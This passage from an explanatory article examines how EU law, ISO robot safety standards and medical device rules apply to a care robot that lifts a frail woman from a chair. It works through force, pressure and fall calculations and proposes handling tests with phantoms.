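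Until this summer, makers also expected to have to follow the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, ended the direct application of those rules to machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) puts the saving at up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized company.

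The European Commission must now write the relevant AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, these will apply from 2 August 2028, about 18 months after the Regulation itself begins to apply. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI increasingly performs the functions of mechanical safeguards and that its failure could kill someone. The concern is reasonable, but workers will have some protection before the AI requirements apply, because outside assessment of self-learning safety functions begins in January 2027.

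Assessors will still need criteria to apply. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that until harmonised standards appear, makers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, consider the state of science and technology. For the chair robot, the state of science would include the AIREC trials' finding that a movement that works on mannequins can hurt people.

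### When a care robot is a medical device

Both editions of ISO 13482 exclude medical devices. In the EU, whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its maker states on the label, in the instructions and in advertising. The US Food and Drug Administration also goes by intended use. The chair robot is probably ordinary machinery if the company sells it as a convenience for anyone who wants help getting up, but it is probably a medical device if the company advertises it for people whose legs are weak after a stroke. Companies usually sell patient hoists as medical devices, so regulators would have good reason to expect the same of a robot that does a hoist's job.

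The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence that a device is safe and does what its maker intends. It comes closer than the other texts to requiring proof that a robot can handle people skillfully. Makers can generally declare compliance themselves for devices in the lowest-risk class, while a notified body checks those in higher classes.

Medical robots for rehabilitation, assessment, compensation or alleviation also have their own standard, which covers "basic safety and essential performance", according to Genorma, a catalogue of standards. In medical electrical equipment, essential performance means a clinical function whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. Holding up a half-raised patient could easily qualify. The maker would then have to show both that the robot can keep holding the patient and that it doesn't squeeze too hard.

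Selling a robot as a medical device is more expensive. DIGITALEUROPE complains that medical devices remain subject to both their own regulation and the AI Act. The cost gives a company a reason to market its robot as a convenience instead, and the frailest customers may buy a product that nobody has tested clinically on people like them.

| Text | Status | Distance | Force | Risk assessment | Skill in handling people | How the maker shows compliance |
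|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-2:2025 | Published | Formula | Limits for each body part | Yes | No | Measurements on the installed application |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Current, under revision | Zones chosen by the maker | Limits the maker must justify | Yes | No | Maker's own verification |
| ISO 13482, revision | Final draft in June 2026 | Similar zones in the 2024 draft | Clause on force control | Yes | No requirements for transporting people | Verification, with a binding annex on safety functions |
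| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | No figure | No figure | Yes | No | Maker's declaration, or outside assessment for self-learning safety functions |
| Medical Device Regulation | In force | No figure | No figure | Yes | Clinical evidence for the intended use | Maker's declaration for the lowest class, outside assessment above it |

### Not injuring someone and protecting them

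The First Law of Robotics, from Isaac Asimov's 1942 science-fiction story *Runaround*, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". Safety standards mostly correspond to the first of these two duties. Zanella and colleagues remark that a maker could trivially avoid unsafe behaviour, as the standards define it, by keeping the robot switched off. A robot that stayed off while the woman fell would break Asimov's law, but none of the texts in the table requires a robot to help her.

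A general duty to protect would require far more of the robot. Suppose it is 2 metres away when her knees give way. Even if it detected the fall instantly, it would have to average 4.7 metres per second to reach her within the 0.43 seconds of a free fall. At that speed, a 100-kilogram robot carries about 1,100 joules, more than the 700 released by the falling humanoid in the earlier example, so rushing to protect her could injure her badly.

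The task is easier if the robot is already holding her. Treating the collapse as a free fall, the average force needed to stop her is:

F = W × (1 + d / s)

W is her weight, d is how far she drops before the arms respond, and s is the distance they take to stop her after that. She weighs 590 newtons, and the arms have 20 centimetres to stop her. If they respond after 0.2 seconds, she has already dropped 20 centimetres and the force is about 1,170 newtons. If they respond after 0.05 seconds, she has dropped just over 1 centimetre and the force is about 630 newtons.

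Faster perception therefore nearly halves the force on her body. But the robot has to distinguish a buckling knee from an ordinary shift of weight in a twentieth of a second, probably by touch. Its arms then have to support more than her weight without sliding up her ribs or wrenching her shoulders. This requires much more dexterity than the robots in the lifting studies have shown.

Asimov also wrote about robots without the second duty. In *Little Lost Robot* (1947), people remove the clause about inaction from some robots because the robots keep dragging workers away from brief, harmless doses of radiation. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin objects that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight, and then choose not to.

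Calvin's objection applies to the chair robot. Once the robot has taken the woman's weight, letting go is both a failure to act and the cause of her fall. A standard can reasonably leave out a general duty to rescue people, but it should require a robot to keep supporting anyone it has begun to lift. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 gives some basis for this, because it defines a safe state as one with no impending hazard, whether or not the power is off.

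### Three proposals, tried on the chair robot

Some engineers would limit standards to what a laboratory can measure. Two laboratories should then reach the same verdict, and a maker knows beforehand what counts as a pass. Pagliarani and colleagues propose a simple measure of contact safety:

margin = 1 − F / F_max

F is the contact force and F_max is the limit for that person and situation. A positive margin means the force is within the limit. Under the factory limit of 140 newtons for a sustained push on the chest, an arm pressing at 120 newtons has a margin of 0.14. An arm that never touches the woman has a margin of 1, so a robot judged only by this measure would score best by leaving her in the chair.

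A fairer test would also set a minimum force. If her legs carry 60 per cent of her weight, the robot has to supply the other 236 newtons, or 118 from each arm. Ignoring friction and the angle of the arms, an acceptable force for each arm is between 118 and 140 newtons. If her legs stop supporting her, each arm has to supply at least 295 newtons, which is above the 140-newton maximum, so no force can meet both limits.

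The complaint that safety rules are too cautious to allow useful contact is true of factory limits applied in a home, but not of the home standard, ISO 13482, which permits contact and does not impose the 140-newton limit. A maker might well borrow the factory limits for lack of better ones, and the protective distance would stop the chair robot from doing its job. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that separation, collision avoidance and speed limits can rule out useful contact when engineers apply them too conservatively.

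Stricter force limits for frail people could make a robot useless to those who most need help standing up. Behrens and colleagues proposed a limit of 80 newtons for a slow press on the breastbone. The safety factor of 0.35 from the simulated washing tests would cut that to 28 newtons, and the robot's two arms could then support less than a tenth of the woman's weight.

When a robot handles a person, it is better to limit pressure than total force. If the padded arms press on 700 square centimetres of her body, even the 1,170-newton catch averages only 1.7 newtons per square centimetre. A standard could limit the highest pressure at any point, the sideways pull on the skin and how long each lasts, while allowing as much total force as her weight requires. Setting those limits would require new research on frail skin and bone.

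Handling tests would show whether the robot can use that force well. A laboratory could seat a 60-kilogram phantom in a chair, have the robot raise it, and make the phantom's knees give way at unpredictable moments. Sensors would record pressure, slipping and joint angles, and the tester would note whether the phantom ended up standing, back in the chair or on the floor. Developers would first have to build a phantom much sturdier than the artificial shoulder by Peiros and colleagues.

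The number of trials is large but manageable. Ruling out a rate above one drop per thousand attempts would take 3,000 attempts without a drop, or 100 hours at two minutes each. A woman who stands up ten times a day needs a much lower rate. Ruling out more than one drop per 100,000 would take 300,000 attempts without a drop, which ten test rigs running continuously could complete in about six weeks. The maker might have to repeat the trials after a major software update.

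The same trials could test whether the robot can predict when it is likely to fail. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest that the robot predict a lower bound for its smallest safety margin during each movement. If it sets the bound at the 1 per cent level, the real margin should fall below it in no more than about 30 of 3,000 attempts. If the bound is zero or less, the robot should choose another action or a fallback, such as leaving her seated and calling someone. Pagliarani and colleagues also want tests with blocked views and noisy sensors, and a check that the robot stops being needlessly cautious once it has better information, because otherwise it could pass by not helping.

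A maker could train its robot on the official test phantom, so laboratories would need to vary the body, chair and clothing without warning. Phantom tests also yield no reports of pain, so the robot would still need supervised trials with its intended users afterwards.

Someone also has to decide whose body the phantom represents. Lee asks in IEEE Spectrum whose gait should set the baseline, and notes the argument that older adults are not systematically represented in the groups writing the standard. BSI reports that consumer representatives helped develop the 2014 edition, but their input cannot replace measurements of how 85-year-olds stand up. A robot tested with a phantom based on 30-year-old volunteers could pass and still pull an elderly woman up before her feet were under her.
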